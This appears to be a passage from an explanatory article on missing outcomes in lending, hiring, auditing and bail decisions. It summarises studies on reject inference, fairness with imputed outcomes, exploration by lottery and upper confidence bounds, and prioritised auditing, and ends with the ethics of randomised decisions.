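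If retraining on everyone's outcomes would converge to a stable model, the corrected method eventually stays within κ / (1 − η) of that model, where κ is the largest gap between the two methods that can arise in one round. κ is small if the lender refuses few people or can set narrow limits. The theorem doesn't show that the corrected model converges, and a stable model may still perform poorly.

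The correction also needs the two-points-per-point figure, or something like it, which a lender with a fixed cutoff can't learn from its approved loans. To estimate it, the lender could ask an expert or approve some applicants at random. In a simulation, 2,000 random approvals gave an estimate of 0.287 when the true value was 0.15. The formula is designed to overestimate, and using the estimate made the model's loss only 0.001 worse.

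That simulation used American credit scores and ran for 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. The corrected method came closest to the stable model. Training on accepted applicants did worse, and adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds barely helped, because those rounds had excluded mostly the same people. A doubly robust estimator failed completely, as expected when a fixed cutoff gives refused applicants no chance of approval.

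### Fairness measured with guessed outcomes

In their May 2026 paper on long-term fairness, Valdrighi and colleagues fill in the missing outcomes with a second model's guesses. They prove that this distorts the measured gap between two groups in a predictable way. For the gap in the share of people who would repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B),

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is the average error of the guesses about those people.

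The invented lender refuses 10% of group A and 70% of group B. If the guesses understate repayment among refused applicants by ten points in both groups, the measured repayment rate is one point too low for group A and seven points too low for group B, so the gap looks six points wider than it is. Guesses that are equally accurate for both groups can therefore make one group look worse. A system rewarded for a small measured gap might also learn to refuse people in a pattern that makes the errors hide the real gap.

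The true gap stays within five points if the measured gap and the error term each stay within 2.5 points. Nobody can observe the errors for refused people, so the method estimates them by reweighting people whom earlier versions of the policy accepted. This requires that decisions depend only on recorded features and that the two groups overlap. Training therefore penalises a policy when the people it refuses look too different from those it has accepted, which pushes it to approve some riskier applicants.

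The table shows the results in a simulated lending market, where the aim was to approve the same share of good borrowers in both groups.

| Training method | True gap | Lender's funds, from a start of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Guessed outcomes, with the penalty | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| An existing fairness method with access to all outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 |

The fairness method with guessed outcomes gained about 60% less than the method that optimized only for profit. Three existing fairness methods ended with true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41 because they measured the gap among accepted people, where their measure is always zero and left no gap to correct. In a simulated school admissions system, no method reached the target of 0.05, and the new one cut the gap only from 0.15 to 0.12.

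Both papers present theorems and simulations, and neither includes a test at a real institution. The starting populations came from real data, but the researchers wrote the rules for how people respond, such as a credit score that rises by one after each repaid loan. In the simulations, outcomes also arrive before the next update. If a lender waited for five-year loans to finish before each update, the 400 rounds in the performative simulation would take 2,000 years.

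### Lending to a random 2% of the refused

The lender can get some of the missing outcomes by exploring, for example by lending to 2% of its refused applicants, chosen by lottery. That would be eight of the 400, typically one from group A and seven from group B.

The lender has to choose the eight applicants at random. If officers picked those who seemed most promising, the lender would learn only about promising applicants. Random selection doesn't depend on the officers' impressions, so it removes the hidden confounding that made all three off-policy estimators fail. It also gives every refused applicant, including people without a credit file whom the rules used to bar, a known 2% chance of selection, so each applicant drawn represents 50 refused applicants.

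The cost depends on how risky the refused applicants are. The next table shows it at two possible default rates for refused applicants in group B, assuming that those in group A default at 6%, like the approved ones.

| | 1,000 applicants | 100,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Loans by lottery | 8 | 800 |
| Of these, in group B | 7 | 700 |
| Profit if 22% of the refused in group B default | $1,600 | $160,000 |
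| Profit if 35% default | −$2,040 | −$204,000 |
| Profit on ordinary loans | $360,000 | $36,000,000 |

Even in the bad case, the lottery costs about 0.6% of the lender's profit. But it is nearly worthless for the small lender, because two or fewer defaults among the seven loans would happen 82% of the time if the true default rate were 22%, and 53% of the time if it were 35%.

The large lender learns much more. If the true rate were 35%, 700 loans would give an estimate of about 35%, plus or minus 3.5 points, which is clearly above the break-even rate. If the true rate were 22%, the range would be about 19% to 25%, and the lender might want a second year of loans to be sure. The second year would be worthwhile, because refusing those applicants would be costing the lender about $4 million a year.

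If the lender runs the lottery every year until the 2026 loans end in 2031, it makes 4,000 such loans before it has a full answer, at a cost of about $1 million in the bad case. Running the lottery for only one year is cheaper but covers borrowers who all faced the same economy. The lender could also check the results early, when a quarter of the defaults have happened. It would then expect about 61 defaults in group B at the higher rate and 39 at the lower one, which is enough to tell the two rates apart. But the estimate of when a quarter of defaults have happened is based on approved borrowers, and refused ones may default sooner.

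Few lenders have published results from random approvals. Kozodoi and colleagues tested reject inference on a random sample from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain. The sample was drawn from all applicants, not just those Monedo would have refused, and the study does not report what it cost. The study's calculations assume an average loan of $375, interest of about 17% and, in one scenario, a loss of half the amount due on a bad loan. Of the random loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of normal ones. Under those assumptions, a random loan returned about $59 less than a normal one, or $117,000 less for the whole sample. This estimate is rough because the loan terms are American averages, and Monedo's normal loans would also have lost money under them.

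The study also estimates that a lender could earn over $20 more per loan by using better default forecasts to set its approval rate. If the random sample led to a gain of that size, it would pay for itself within about 6,000 loans.

### Hiring as exploration

With a lottery, the lender spends as much on applicants it already understands as on those it doesn't. It could instead favour applicants whose estimated profit is uncertain. In the earlier example of cautious learning, the lender subtracted two standard errors from each category's estimated profit. An "upper confidence bound" algorithm adds them instead. Suppose two categories each have a recorded default rate of 40%, for an estimated loss of $600 per loan. With five past loans and a standard error of about $775, the score is +$950, so the lender tries again, and bad luck in the first five loans no longer excludes the category permanently.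 With 500 past loans and a standard error of $77, the score is about −$446, and the lender refuses.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) applied this idea to 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between 2016 and 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only a tenth of interviews led to a hire. The paper compared the recruiters with two algorithms that retrained as new results came in. One picked the applicants it predicted were most likely to be hired if interviewed, and the other added a bonus to the scores of applicants whose chances were more uncertain.

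| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Algorithm without exploration | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Algorithm with exploration | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

The algorithm without exploration more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, even though it was learning throughout. The algorithm with exploration raised that share well above the recruiters' level, but it led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the other algorithm.

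Both algorithms were tested on old records, and neither chose who was actually interviewed. The demographic shares are exact because the company knew who had applied. The hiring rates are estimated from interviewed applicants with similar résumés, because most of the people the algorithms picked never had an interview. These estimates are probably least reliable for the exploring algorithm, which gives priority to applicants unlike those the company usually interviewed. That algorithm could also learn only from the picks that recruiters had interviewed.

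The estimates are more believable because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers didn't. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters selected did no better than those lenient recruiters selected, so the strict recruiters don't seem to have had useful extra information.

A bigger reservation is that "hired" records the company's own decision. If its interviewers were biased, both algorithms learned to favor the applicants those interviewers preferred. Li and colleagues found that high scores were also associated with better performance ratings and more promotions, but they had such data for only a small number of employees. In the 2020 version of the paper, they also simulated changes in applicant quality over time, and exploration helped the algorithm detect them.

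### Which hidden outcomes are worth paying for

Some outcomes missing from an institution's records have already occurred, and the institution can pay to find them. A tax authority that audits only suspicious returns learns nothing about evasion on returns that look honest, which is why the US Internal Revenue Service has also audited returns at random. Similarly, a hospital might trace patients who went elsewhere for later treatment.

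Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, works out which outcomes to reveal first. The aim is to pin down a model's largest errors, such as the average of its worst 5%, which depends heavily on the cases nobody has checked. For each hidden case, the priority is

(range of possible outcome probabilities) × (difference the outcome makes to the excess error) / (cost of revealing it).

The excess error is the part of the error above a chosen cutoff. The range comes from a sensitivity assumption like those used for the earlier bounds. In the table, the odds of default among hidden cases are within a factor of three of the odds among similar observed cases. Errors are squared, as in the Brier score, and the cutoff is 0.25.

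| Predicted and observed default rate | Possible rate if hidden | Difference in excess error | Cost | Priority per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% to 25% | 0.56 | $10 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 8% to 43% | 0.39 | $30 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 0 | $10 | 0 |

When the model predicts 50%, the outcome is hardest to guess, but the squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so an auditor looking for large errors learns nothing from checking that case. A confident prediction is worth checking because it could be badly wrong.

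Mansouri proves that, for a fixed model and cutoff, revealing cases in this order reaches a given level of certainty at the lowest cost. In a test on LendingClub loans, he hid some known repayment outcomes and then revealed about 16% of them. Choosing which to reveal by priority removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's large errors, compared with 16% for choosing at random.

The result still depends on assuming that the factor of three holds for the cases that stay hidden. A random audit narrows the range more slowly, but its estimate for all the hidden cases doesn't need such an assumption. The method also can't recover an outcome that never happened. Of 390,644 LendingClub applications from 2012, 180,903 came from people with recorded credit scores below 660. None of them received a loan, so only lending to such people could reveal how often they repay.

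### Deciding people's cases by lottery

Lending by lottery treats applicants with identical records differently, and jailing defendants at random to collect data would be much more troubling. Liu and colleagues note that defendants are presumed innocent, so courts should reserve detention for those at greatest risk of missing court or committing another crime. Random detention would violate that principle. It would also be hard to reconcile with the law in New York, where judges may consider only whether a defendant will return to court.

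Detaining people at random would also be pointless, because the court lacks outcomes for people it detains, and detaining more people adds none. Random refusals of credit are useless for the same reason. An institution can therefore limit randomisation to releasing or approving a few people it would otherwise have detained or refused, without losing any of the information it needs. If a court also wants to know how detention affects people, it can compare those released by lottery with those it detained as usual.

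Leniency can still do harm. Someone released by lottery may hurt a person who never agreed to the experiment. Borrowers can also be harmed by loans they can't repay, and two thirds of Monedo's randomly approved customers fell at least three months behind on their payments. To reduce these risks, a court could exclude people accused of violence from the lottery, and a lender could cap loan sizes, but the results would then apply only to the people and terms included.

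Another way to limit the harm is to randomise only near the threshold, where the institution is close to indifferent between approving and rejecting. The invented lender loses an average of $80 on an applicant with a 27% chance of default and $1,000 on one with a 50% chance. With this approach, however, the lender learns only about people it nearly approved. If they do well, it can lower the threshold and test the next band of applicants, but with five-year loans, four steps take 20 years.

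Lotteries are easiest to defend where places are scarce, as in Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme, because some eligible children would have missed out under any rule. If the neediest should come first, a school can admit them directly and draw lots among the rest. The argument doesn't apply to bail, since a court has no fixed number of releases to share out.

Medicine is different again, because doctors see the outcome of whichever treatment they give, and often neither option is the lenient one. The usual justification for randomising is that doctors don't know which treatment is better and that patients consent. A patient in a coma after cardiac arrest can't consent. Keeping randomly chosen patients on life support for longer would reveal some of the recoveries that are missed when it is withdrawn earlier, but it would also prolong other patients' deaths.

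Many bail decisions already depend on chance, because a duty roster determines which judge hears the case. This weakens the objection that a lottery would introduce luck, but it hardly justifies adding more. The better defence of a lottery is that refusing to explore also harms people. Applicants in group C would have repaid 85% of their loans, but none of them will ever get one under the lender's current rule.
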